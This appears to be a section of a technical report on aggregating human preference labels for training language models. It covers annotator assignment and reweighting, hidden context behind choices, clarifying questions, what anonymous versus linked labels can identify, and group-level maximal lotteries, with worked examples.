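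The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose both the next comparison and the annotator who should judge it, to learn as much as possible from each label. If annotators have the same preferences and differ only in reliability, sending hard pairs to the most reliable people reduces errors. But if they disagree about what is good, the same procedure gives some people more votes on some pairs.

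A developer who can't randomise can reweight the labels afterwards. Tomlinson and colleagues divide each record's weight by the probability that the person would see those options, which makes the data resemble random assignment. In the running example, this means multiplying A-supporters' labels on A and C by 0.6/0.3 = 2 and B-supporters' labels by 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. This returns the learned P(A ≻ C) to 0.6, and the same correction on the other pairs makes A the Condorcet winner again.

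Reweighting requires every kind of annotator to have some chance of judging every kind of pair. It also requires the recorded traits to capture everything that links people to the pairs they see. This is plausible if the developer's own software assigns the pairs and logs the probabilities, but much less so if users decide what to rate. The method corrects only for which pairs people see, so annotators who label more than others still have too much influence unless the developer also adjusts for how much each person labels.

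The correction also makes estimates less precise. By a standard approximation, 1,000 reweighted labels on A and C are about as informative as 700 ordinary ones. If A-supporters had supplied only 5% of the labels on that pair, each of their labels would have a weight of 12, and 1,000 labels would be about as informative as 140 ordinary ones. If they had supplied none, no weighting could recover their views.

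When Tomlinson and colleagues applied reweighting to the Expedia bookings, price appeared to matter much less to travellers. They suggest that because Expedia had already shown people hotels that suited them, many picked the cheapest. The explanation is plausible, but they had no bookings from randomly chosen lists of hotels to check it against. In simulations where they could compare predictions with choices from random sets, reweighting improved the predictions of simple models.

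Another remedy is to record who supplied each label, or at least their relevant traits, and include this information in the preference model. The developer can then predict how each kind of person would judge every pair and average the predictions using the same weights for every pair. This requires the recorded traits to explain people's preferences, and Tomlinson and colleagues consider that harder than explaining which options people saw. The models in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment were given each label's objective and still did little better than guessing on mismatched prompts at ρ = 1, because their training data had no examples of those combinations of prompt and objective.

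Without annotator identities, a developer would have to infer the groups from the labels. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers this way, but the same method failed in their experiment with sentence lengths.

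## What happens when the circumstances behind a choice are missing from the prompt?

Even if the same people judge every pair, their choices may depend on something the prompt leaves out. A doctor might want a technical answer at work and a plain one to pass on to a relative, yet type the same question both times. The learned probability averages over these different purposes just as it averages over people with different tastes.

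As with the gift requests, an output of 0.6 could come from differences between people or between purposes, and comparing repeated labels on the same pair could distinguish the two. The table compares a case where 60% of people always choose y with one where everyone chooses y for 60% of purposes. Each entry is the chance that two labels agree (own arithmetic).

| Source of the two labels | People differ | Purposes differ |
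|---|---|---|
| One person, two randomly drawn purposes | 100% | 52% |
| Two random people, the same purpose | 52% | 100% |

A dataset with one label per comparison and no record of purpose contains neither kind of repetition.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that preferences often depend on circumstances. They use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which are supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and nonbasic ones, which are not. Many comparisons, perhaps most, require nonbasic judgments. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes that no static preference model can capture this kind of variation. That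 is true of a model given only the prompt and the responses, but a developer could add the circumstances to the input.

### A Condorcet winner that is never the favourite

Suppose people ask "What is inflation?" for three equally common purposes. The possible responses are a technical definition (A), a story about the price of sweets (B), a joke about prices (C) and a plain paragraph (D). Everyone agrees on the best response for each purpose. All calculations for this example are this report's own.

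| Purpose | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Revising for an exam | A, D, B, C |
| Explaining inflation to a child | B, D, C, A |
| Opening a speech | C, D, A, B |

The other three responses form a cycle, but D beats each of them for two of the three purposes, so it wins every comparison with probability 2/3. D is therefore the Condorcet winner, and unpenalised NLHF always returns it. Score-based training would too, because D has the highest average win rate. Yet for each purpose, everyone prefers another response to D.

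A policy that knew the purpose z could give A, B or C as appropriate. If q(z) is the share of requests with purpose z, its win rate against D would be

Σ_z q(z) · p(π(z) ≻ D | x, z) = 1.

The pooled game cannot represent the adaptive policy, because the game's payoff depends only on how often each policy gives each response. In that game, the adaptive policy would count as an equal mixture of A, B and C, which beats D only one third of the time. The adaptive policy does better because it matches responses to purposes, and P contains no information about that match.

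When information is incomplete, voting theorists call an option a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in what is missing, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) draws on this work and notes that an acceptable action may be available before preferences are fully known. A response that wins for every purpose is a necessary winner. It also wins in the pooled matrix, so NLHF finds it even when the purpose is unknown. In the inflation example, A, B and C are possible winners, but D is not, because it wins for no single purpose.

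### Is the compromise a mistake?

If the policy can never learn the purpose, D is a defensible choice because everyone gets their second choice. Always answering A would give a third of users their favourite, a third their third choice and a third their last.

The case for D weakens once the policy has evidence about the purpose. If the user has mentioned homework, for instance, the exam becomes more likely. A beats D exactly when the probability of the exam is above one half. The same holds for B and C with their own purposes, so D is the Condorcet winner only while no purpose is more likely than not.

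A majority may not be enough to justify giving up a safe answer. Suppose that a user's favourite response is worth 1 to them, D is worth 0.9 and the other two are worth almost nothing. To maximise average utility, the policy should be about 90% sure of the purpose before it abandons D. If D were worth only 0.2, even a blind guess among A, B and C would do better. Both cases produce the same rankings and the same matrix P, so the developer cannot work out from P how sure the policy needs to be.

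The matrix would also be the same if the three rankings belonged to three equally large groups of people with fixed tastes. The policy could find out which group a user belongs to and serve that user's taste, though no one's ranking would change. Serving individual tastes may be enough when an answer affects only the person who asked. But suppose the groups disagree about which definition a public encyclopedia should print. Asking one reader would change whose favourite gets printed, and two thirds of readers would still prefer D. D's majorities are a reason to compromise in this case. When only purposes differ, there is no dispute to settle, because everyone agrees that exam candidates should get A.

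### Whose purposes the labels reflect

Annotators usually judge prompts that someone else wrote. In Pitis and colleagues' model, an annotator infers the user's intent from the prompt and then chooses. The weights in P therefore reflect the purposes annotators imagine, which may differ from users' actual purposes. If annotators imagined an exam 60% of the time and each other purpose 20% of the time, A would beat C and D by 60% to 40% and B by 80% to 20%. NLHF would then always return A, although two thirds of actual users would prefer D to A.

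In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when evaluators no longer have to guess the missing context. They took 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets, of which three language models all classified 1,881 as needing more context. The researchers supplied that context as follow-up questions with answers. For the query "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. Everyone who evaluated a given pair of responses with context saw the same answers to the follow-up questions.

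Context raised agreement by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among AI evaluators and 3 to 5 points among people. It also reversed the ranking of some pairs of models. The modest gain among people suggests that they disagreed only partly because they guessed differently about the user, though they may not have fully considered the context. Language models invented the contexts, so the study can't show which purposes real users had.

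Malaviya and colleagues also found signs that when models lack context, their responses suit users from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies better than other users. Human and AI evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this, so the evidence is tentative.

### Detecting missing context

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context without recording it. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. If people judge a response by different standards, its distribution should be wide. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate

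r² = Var(mean scores) / [Var(mean scores) + average variance within responses].

A low value means much of the variation in scores comes from something missing from the model's input. In a simulation where a hidden variable affected only the top fifth of the alternatives, the method correctly gave those alternatives wide distributions.

They then used the dataset that combines comparisons made for helpfulness with ones made for harmlessness. The table shows r² for two versions of the method, one that predicts a mean and a variance for each response and one that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores.

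| Training labels | Mean and variance | Fixed set of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² falls when the two kinds of label are mixed, as it should. But no general threshold separates worrying values from safe ones, since 0.53 comes from mixed labels in one version and a single objective in the other. The researchers also knew which labels to separate for comparison, but a developer who doesn't know the hidden context would not. And because disagreement between people also widens the distributions, a developer cannot tell from r² whether to ask users about their purpose or deal with a conflict between groups.

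Later work has tried to make the context explicit. Pitis and colleagues object that a distribution of scores represents a reversal of preference without resolving it. They built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which each choice between two responses appears with two contexts that favour opposite responses, so a model that doesn't see the context can do no better than guess. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class would prefer the version with nutritional facts, while another context favours the version about economic effects.

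The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such examples, and it used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested. However, GPT-4 Turbo had written the examples, and the researchers acknowledge that their method makes the right choice rather easy once the context is known.

They also show how errors in identifying the context affect the result. Let Δ_c be the true difference in utility between two responses in context c, and let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate of it. If the model wrongly infers context ĉ, then

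|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error that would remain with the correct context, and the second is the effect of using the wrong one. Confusing two contexts therefore does little harm when people's preferences are similar in both. In the inflation example, mistaking an exam for a speech would give users their last choice instead of their favourite response.

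Developers could also learn about circumstances during data collection. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking annotators for the reasons behind their choices, or inferring their objectives from demographic information and past interactions.

### A separate equilibrium for each recorded context

Once the context is recorded, a developer can solve a separate game for each context. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called NashEval, in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. It chooses among AI systems, which they call agents, instead of individual responses. For example, it can decide which language model should answer a given prompt. The context can be the prompt, the task or the user's group, and the output is a mixture of agents that is hard to beat in that context.

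The data usually compare only a few agents in any one context. NashEval therefore estimates both the expected margin μ between two agents and the probability e that the data contain a comparison between them. For simple pairwise data, each record then gives the corrected value

Γ = μ + (S/e) · (Z − μ),

where S is 1 if the comparison took place and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Suppose that the estimated margin is 0.2, the true margin is 0.4 and a quarter of the records contain the comparison. The average of Γ is 0.2 + ¼ · 4 · (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the correction removes the error (own arithmetic). More generally, the average is right if either μ or e is right.

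In a second stage, NashEval trains a model that takes the context and outputs a mixture of agents. The training minimises the largest advantage an opponent could gain under the corrected margins. A penalty term makes the solution unique and can also account for each agent's running cost.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on ten language models with 8,742 prompts, and on five simulated driving agents in 256 configurations. Three judges with different but consistent rankings supplied the preferences. The table gives the average exploitability, the margin by which the best possible opponent would win, so lower is better.

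| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each context, with a correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

Conditioning on context helped in both tests, but the advantage on language models was small. If there were no ties, the best opponent would still win about 69% of comparisons against NashEval, compared with 71% against the single lottery (own arithmetic). Ma and colleagues write that head-to-head results favour NashEval over every competitor, but in their language-model results an uncorrected Bradley–Terry method narrowly beats it, by a margin of 0.014.

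NLHF already conditions on the prompt, and it could also condition on other recorded circumstances. In the inflation example, if the user's purpose were recorded, separate games would return A, B and C. Without that record, NashEval would still average over purposes. Like the reweighting described earlier, this method assumes no unrecorded confounding.

### Inferring the context or asking for it

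Past choices can reveal some circumstances. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 of a user's preferences were enough to infer a useful profile, which their model could apply to other comparisons. This approach suits stable traits such as expertise better than it suits a purpose that changes with each request. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also tries to infer what people value from examples of their preferences, but reports that simply giving a model pairwise choices is not enough.

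A policy can also ask a clarifying question about the purpose. The pooled game can treat this question as another response, Q, though it cannot represent a policy that adapts to the purpose without asking. Annotators who see only Q and D may prefer D because it at least answers the prompt. But if they judge the whole conversation, including the answer that follows the question, and don't mind being asked, they will prefer Q to D for every purpose and never prefer another response to Q. If they slightly prefer shorter conversations, A would beat Q for exam candidates, but Q would still beat each of A, B and C by two to one and D unanimously, so NLHF would choose to ask.

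Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used labels of this kind in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Their questions came from Google searches, and many had several correct answers depending on what the user meant. For example, "football" can refer to different sports. Each answer that human annotators had identified stood for one simulated user. During training, a clarifying question's score was the share of these users who got the answer they expected, and ties went to answering directly.

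The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The F1 score, here out of 100, rises when the model gives users the answers they expect and falls when it gives wrong answers.

| Method | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, trained with a reward model based on single replies | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
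| Always ask, trained on final outcomes | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Choose whether to ask, trained on final outcomes | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Training on final outcomes produced better questions than training on preferences between single replies. But asking helped almost as much on unambiguous questions as on ambiguous ones, which means that much of the gain must come from something other than learning which meaning the user intended. The simulated users knew the expected answer, so their replies may have hinted at it, although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright.

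The model that answered directly had learned from example answers, not from preferences, so the experiment does not show how much asking would improve on a policy trained by NLHF.

Asking also takes the user's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a method that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the burden on the user. In the inflation example, if D is worth 0.9, a question that leads to the user's favourite response is worth asking only if the burden is less than 0.1. If D is worth 0.2, a blind guess is worth about 0.33, so the burden can be as high as 0.67.

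Asking a question cannot lower expected utility if asking carries no penalty. For any fixed response, expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities of the purposes. The expected utility of the best response is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. The updated probabilities, averaged over the possible replies, equal the original ones. By Jensen's inequality, the average expected utility after a reply is therefore at least as high as before the question. The argument assumes that the same responses are available before and after the question, and that the policy interprets the reply correctly.

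Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. With examples from other users in its prompt, the method satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for the users in the examples. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A policy that always asked did about 6 points worse than the method. Language models played the users, so the results do not show how much real people would mind the questions.

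In a separate question-answering test where simulated users could correct an unsuitable answer, the method asked fewer questions because a correction often provided the same information. When corrections are easy, the case for compromise is also weaker. If every user who asks about inflation corrects any response except their favourite, all of them will correct D, but a third will accept A. A compromise is more useful when users would put up with a poor answer or leave without correcting it.

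## What is lost when labels are anonymous, and how much identity restores it?

Preference data are anonymous if they do not record which labels came from the same person. A developer can estimate P from such data, but very different populations can have the same P. Suppose that in one population, half the annotators always choose A over B and the other half always choose B, while in another, every annotator chooses by tossing a coin. P(A ≻ B) is 1/2 in both. Always answering A would go against a firm preference of half the first population, but would not go against anyone's preference in the second.

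The same can happen when everyone has a firm ranking, as with the two tied electorates described earlier. The table gives another example with three responses, calculated for this report.

| | Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | All six rankings equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairwise probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share whose favourite is A, B, C | 50%, 0%, 50% | One third each |
| Share who rank B second | 100% | 33% |
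| Share who rank B last | 0% | 33% |

B is a compromise only in the first population, but NLHF gives it no advantage in either. Every comparison is tied, so every policy is an equilibrium of the unpenalised game. With the penalty, the equilibrium is the reference policy, so training would leave the model unchanged (own derivation). If each label comes from an independently drawn person, anonymous data contain no information about the population beyond P. No method that receives only P can treat these populations differently, however many labels the developer collects.

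Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much P leaves open for a single comparison. Besides firm disagreement and random choice, they consider people who would have answered "neither" but had to pick a response, which they assume these people do by tossing a fair coin. Let m be the majority margin and a the share of such hidden non-answers. Let D be the variance, across people, of each person's own margin, which is their probability of choosing y minus their probability of choosing y′. Any combination that satisfies

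a ≤ 1 − |m| and D ≤ 1 − a − m²

fits the same anonymous data. For a learned probability of 0.6, m is 0.2, so D could be anything from 0 to 0.96 (own arithmetic). A developer therefore can't tell whether to treat the disagreement as noise, personalise the answers or ask the user for more information.

### What anonymous data cannot reveal about average utility

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove two impossibility results for developers who want to maximise average utility. The response with the highest average utility can differ from the one that averaged choice probabilities favour. They divide people into types with different utilities. The first result is that no method can reliably learn from anonymous data how responses rank by average utility if there are at least two types and choice probabilities change continuously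 with utility.

One proof multiplies everyone's utilities by k, then adds enough indifferent people that the original population makes up only 1/k of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but as k grows, nearly every label becomes a coin toss. A method that needs a fixed number of labels for given average utilities would have to find the right ranking from labels that are almost all coin tosses, which look the same whichever ranking is right.

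For example, if everyone prefers A to B by one unit of utility, P(A ≻ B) is 0.73 under the Bradley–Terry model. If 1% of people prefer A by 100 units and the rest are indifferent, the average utility difference is still one unit, but P(A ≻ B) is only 0.505. The developer would then need about 27,000 labels for a 95% chance that most of them favor A. If 0.1% of people prefer A by 1,000 units, the number rises to 2.7 million (own arithmetic).

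This example needs extreme utilities, and enough labels would reveal that A is better. Another proof by Shirali and colleagues has neither limitation. If one half of a population chooses y with probability 2/3 + t and the other half with probability 2/3 − t, P is 2/3 for any t, but the average utility gap is 0.69 when t is 0 and 1.41 when t is 0.3 (own arithmetic). The proof combines groups like these that favour different responses, so that every pairwise probability is one half while one response has a higher average utility than the rest. The population of 19% and 81% in the discussion of distortion has the same property.

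The second result concerns how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with anonymous data, no method that minimises a sum of losses over records can give a consistent estimate of the variance of people's utility gaps, meaning one that converges to the true value as data accumulate. Most machine learning methods are of this kind.

### Two labels from the same person

The second obstacle disappears if the developer knows that certain pairs of labels came from the same person. Suppose a random person judges y against y′ twice, and the two choices are independent given that person's preferences. Let J₁ be the probability that they choose y both times, and J₂ the probability that they choose y first and y′ second. Then J₁ + J₂ equals P, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of people's choice probabilities. The table applies this to the two populations from the start of the section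 (my arithmetic).

| | Half always choose A, half always B | Everyone tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| J₂ | 0 | 1/4 |
| Chance that repeat labels agree | 100% | 50% |
| Variance of choice probabilities | 1/4 | 0 |

Two labels per person also distinguish the two populations with three responses, because half of the people in the first choose both A over B and B over C, compared with one sixth in the second.

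Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement, D, by subtracting the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves from the rate at which two different people disagree. The difference is exactly D/2. Repeat labels from the same person do not reveal hidden non-answers, so annotators also need an option to abstain. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per comparison, those labels alone were little better than guessing at telling whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise or ask. Only repeats and abstentions together distinguished all three cases reliably. For a single comparison whose D is 0.1 away from a decision threshold, however, the paper's guarantee requires about 15,000 repeat pairs for 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

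Shirali and colleagues reduce this burden by training a joint-likelihood model that generalises across comparisons. It takes two comparisons and predicts the probability that one person would choose the second response in both. The training label is 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. The two comparisons may be about different prompts, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. To obtain J₁ and J₂, the developer enters one comparison twice, in the same order or with the responses swapped. If the data contain no real repeats, these estimates rely on extrapolation.

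They use the result to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate score model and assumes that everyone has the same utilities. Let h be the average utility gap implied by the policy and V the estimated variance of people's gaps. Standard DPO fits P with the logistic function σ(h). The corrected version uses

P ≈ σ(h) + ½ · σ″(h) · V,

where V is the variance of choice probabilities divided by σ′(h)².

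The correction does not always help. The table shows its results for the two populations from the discussion of unsure annotators. B has the higher average utility in both. Each entry is the average utility gap in favour of A, with unlimited data and training that starts from h = 0 (own arithmetic).

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | −0.64 | −1.10 |
| Standard DPO | −0.41 | 0.24 |
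| Corrected DPO | −0.55 | 0.60 |

The correction removes more than half the error in the first population but increases the error in the second, where a small minority strongly prefers B. The variance measures how much people's preferences differ, but not which side has the stronger preferences.

### Labels from every type

Richer data, in which one person of each type labels every comparison, allow an exact method. Let Δ_u be the utility gap between y and y′ for type u. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that type u chooses y are exp(Δ_u). The odds that everyone chooses y rather than everyone choosing y′ are the product of these, exp(Σ_u Δ_u), so unanimous comparisons reveal the sum of the gaps and hence their average. Shirali and colleagues give a loss that trains on these comparisons alone and converges to the policy that maximizes average utility minus the usual penalty for departing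 from the reference policy.

This wastes a lot of data. If ten types each chose y with probability 0.7, they would be unanimous less than 3% of the time (own arithmetic). Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and reference policies must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy. A developer can use all the data by training a separate score model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more computation and storage. A developer who wants the majority's choice does not face this trade-off, because averaging the types' labels gives P directly and uses the disagreements too.

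The researchers tested both methods in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types. The responses with the highest average utility lay on either side of a compromise. Standard DPO favoured the compromise, while the correction based on paired labels moved the policy towards the better responses. The loss based on unanimous labels came close to the best policy.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on human-feedback prompts with simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. With anonymous labels, the score model's ranking agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO's on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. But the researchers resampled the three simulated annotators' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so no comparison was discarded. Real annotators would have to supply many extra labels to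 match this, and some might never agree.

### One choice among three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as relevance and style. Suppose half the population has weights b and the other half has the opposite weights −b. The first half chooses y with probability σ(z), where z is their utility for y minus their utility for the alternative, and the second half chooses y with probability σ(−z). These probabilities sum to one, so their average, P, is one half for every pair, whatever b is. One binary choice per person therefore cannot identify b, even with infinitely many people.

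A choice among three responses does depend on b. Suppose A, B and C have utilities k, 0 and −k for half the population and −k, 0 and k for the other half. The table shows how often people choose B (my arithmetic).

| k | B chosen from A, B and C | A chosen over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| Very large | 0% | 50% |

As preferences become stronger, fewer people choose the middle response. An indifferent population and a polarised one therefore give different data, even though each person answers only once and anonymously.

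Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a model in which utilities follow a normal distribution and may be correlated across responses. Pairwise probabilities do not determine the correlations, but choices among three do. They also point out an identity that holds whenever choices follow rankings:

P(i ≻ j ≻ k) = P(j ≻ k) − P(j is the best of the three).

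With three responses i, j and k, everyone who prefers j to k either puts j first or has the ranking i, j, k. The share with that ranking is therefore the share who prefer j to k minus the share who put j first, so P and the three-way choices together give the share of people with every ranking. In the populations that rank three responses, the share with A, B, C is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the first and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the second.

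Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an econometric theorem for recovering the whole distribution of weights from three-way choices. The theorem requires the features to vary enough and to be independent of the annotators' preferences. The second condition fails if, for example, experts mostly judge technical answers, so three-way choices do not solve the problem of different people labelling different comparisons.

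A test of the idea used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases that described different traits. The algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and training a policy for each type with those probabilities as weights. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked that personality's preferred phrase higher.

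| Training | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known, large dataset | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposites, but most of the gap to training with known types remained. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in each three-way choice, which shows that one response beat two others instead of just one.

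### How many labels per person are enough?

Halpern and colleagues' survey reports a result by Ge and colleagues that two binary comparisons per person can be enough. This is consistent with the impossibility proof by Chidambaram and colleagues, which allows only one comparison per person. Ge and colleagues also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, but they assume that choices are not random and add some further conditions.

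The case of two features shows why a second comparison by the same person helps. Each person's weights correspond to a direction on a circle, and one comparison reveals which half of the circle contains that direction. If opposite directions are equally common, every half-circle contains half the population, so single comparisons reveal nothing else about how directions are distributed. Two comparisons by the same person narrow the direction to a smaller slice, and the shares of people in all such slices determine the whole distribution (own derivation).

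Without such structure, neither two comparisons nor a three-way choice is enough. Six responses have 720 possible rankings, which split into two sets of 360 according to whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach them from some fixed ranking. Suppose one population contains only the even rankings, all equally common, and another contains only the odd rankings, also equally common. Two comparisons involve at most four responses, and swapping two of the remaining responses turns each even ranking into an odd one without changing either answer. The two populations therefore give identical data, and the same argument applies to a three-way choice (own derivation).

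*Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that people's utilities depend on r shared dimensions, which need not be known in advance. Under this assumption, learning everyone's preferences takes about r(1 + n/N) comparisons per person, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of items and N is the number of people.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also combines a shared representation of responses with a short list of weights for each person. Its error bound has one term that shrinks as the total number of labels grows and another that shrinks only as each person supplies more labels. Recruiting more people therefore improves the shared representation but doesn't make up for having few labels from each person.

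Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume no relationship between different people's utilities, or between one person's utilities on different tasks. They ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison for a developer to rank options by average utility. In the worst case, this number grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. No method can improve on this worst case, but one of theirs randomizes the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average.

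Their analysis explains why two repeats of the same comparison may not be enough. If a person chooses y with probability p, their utility gap, in units of 1/β, is

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k [p^k − (1 − p)^k]/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

With d repeats, a developer can estimate the first d terms. The first is 2p − 1, whose average over people is the majority margin. The second is (2p − 1)/2, so two repeats still rank responses in the same order as P. In the second population from the discussion of unsure annotators, each person would need to judge the pair 14 times before this estimate favoured B, the response with the higher average utility (own arithmetic). People may also remember their earlier answers, which would make the repeats non-independent and make annotators look more decided than they are.

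The table sets out the different results.

| Source | Assumptions about people | Goal | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Weighted sum of known features, random choices | Distribution of types | One choice among three |
| Ge and colleagues | Weighted sum of features, no randomness, further conditions | Distribution of types | Two binary choices |
| *Preference Completion* | r shared dimensions, random choices | Each person's preferences | About r(1 + n/N) binary choices |
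| Aiyer and Shao | No shared structure, random choices | Ranking by average utility | Repeats in proportion to log(1/Δ) |

### Which goals need this information?

If P is a sound vote count, a developer can find the Condorcet winner or a maximal lottery without knowing which labels came from the same person. Annotator identities would still help the developer check that P is sound, for example by showing whether a few annotators supplied most of the labels on one pair.

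P is not enough, however, for proportional shares, where each response appears as often as people rank it first. For those, the developer needs linked labels, three-way choices or some other source of information about whole rankings.

Protecting groups also requires more than P. A developer who wants to protect people in a particular country needs to know which annotators live there, and a code that links one person's labels would not reveal this. If the groups are unknown, linked labels may help the developer find them, as in EM-DPO.

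Egalitarian welfare, which gives priority to the people who are worst off, depends on the distribution of preferences too. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, so it can't show when a broadly acceptable response would be fairer. Even with unlimited labels, comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities would leave their choices unchanged but could change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues therefore conclude that preference data alone can't define the goal of maximising the lowest utility. A model that computes utility from features avoids the ambiguity by fixing the zero point in advance.

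Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown constants by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much utility it loses compared with the policy trained for it, and the constants cancel in this difference. They simulated 1,500 training users from four countries' opinion polls, with 32 questions each, and used EM-DPO to infer the groups. Their combined policy had a maximum regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. The utilities in this measurement came from the group policies, so the result depends on how well EM-DPO recovered the groups.

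### Recording identity without recording names

Linking labels by annotator can reduce privacy. Someone's choices between answers about religion, health or politics can reveal a lot about them, even if the dataset replaces their name with a random code. Thirty-two binary questions allow more than four billion patterns of answers (own arithmetic), so a person's pattern could easily be unique. Anyone who already knew some of the answers might be able to find that person's record and read the rest.

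The developer can limit this risk by recording only as much identity information as the method needs. The joint-likelihood model needs pairs of labels from the same person, so the software could give each annotator a new code after every second comparison. Three-way choices need no code. EM-DPO with binary choices and Park and colleagues' personal models require longer histories, which reveal more about each annotator.

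Some current datasets, such as Community Alignment and MultiPref, can support this kind of analysis, since their statistics depend on knowing which annotator supplied each label. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which gives 2,211 pairs of labels from one person (own arithmetic), although this does not show whether anyone judged the same two responses twice. LM Arena, a website where users compare answers from different language models, has far fewer votes per user. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 dataset contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

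## How much does pooling hide in real data, and how could the training game be changed?

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can compute a separate table of majority margins for each group and see what averaging the tables changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for votes that compare finished language models. It begins with an invented example in which English and Spanish speakers compare three models. Each cell gives the majority margin.

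| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 1 over model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The groups disagree only about models 1 and 3. Model 1 is the Condorcet winner among English speakers, while the Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle. If English speakers supply a share α of the votes on every pair, the pooled margin of model 1 over model 3 is 0.6(2α − 1), and the other two margins stay at 0.6.

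When the English share is 55%, model 1 wins every comparison and the maximal lottery always selects it. When the share is 45%, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the lottery selects models 1 and 3 with probability 0.48 each and model 2 with probability 0.05 (own arithmetic). Almost all of this change happens at 50%, where model 1 loses about half of its probability to model 3.

Munos and colleagues present smoothness as an advantage of NLHF, but in their example the same cycle persists as the groups' shares vary. Here, a small change in the shares creates the cycle. A developer who recruits slightly more Spanish speakers could therefore get a very different policy, even though every annotator is consistent and the preference model makes no errors.

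The pooled result can also be bad for one group. At an English share of 55%, Spanish speakers always get model 1, although they prefer model 3 to it by 80% to 20%.

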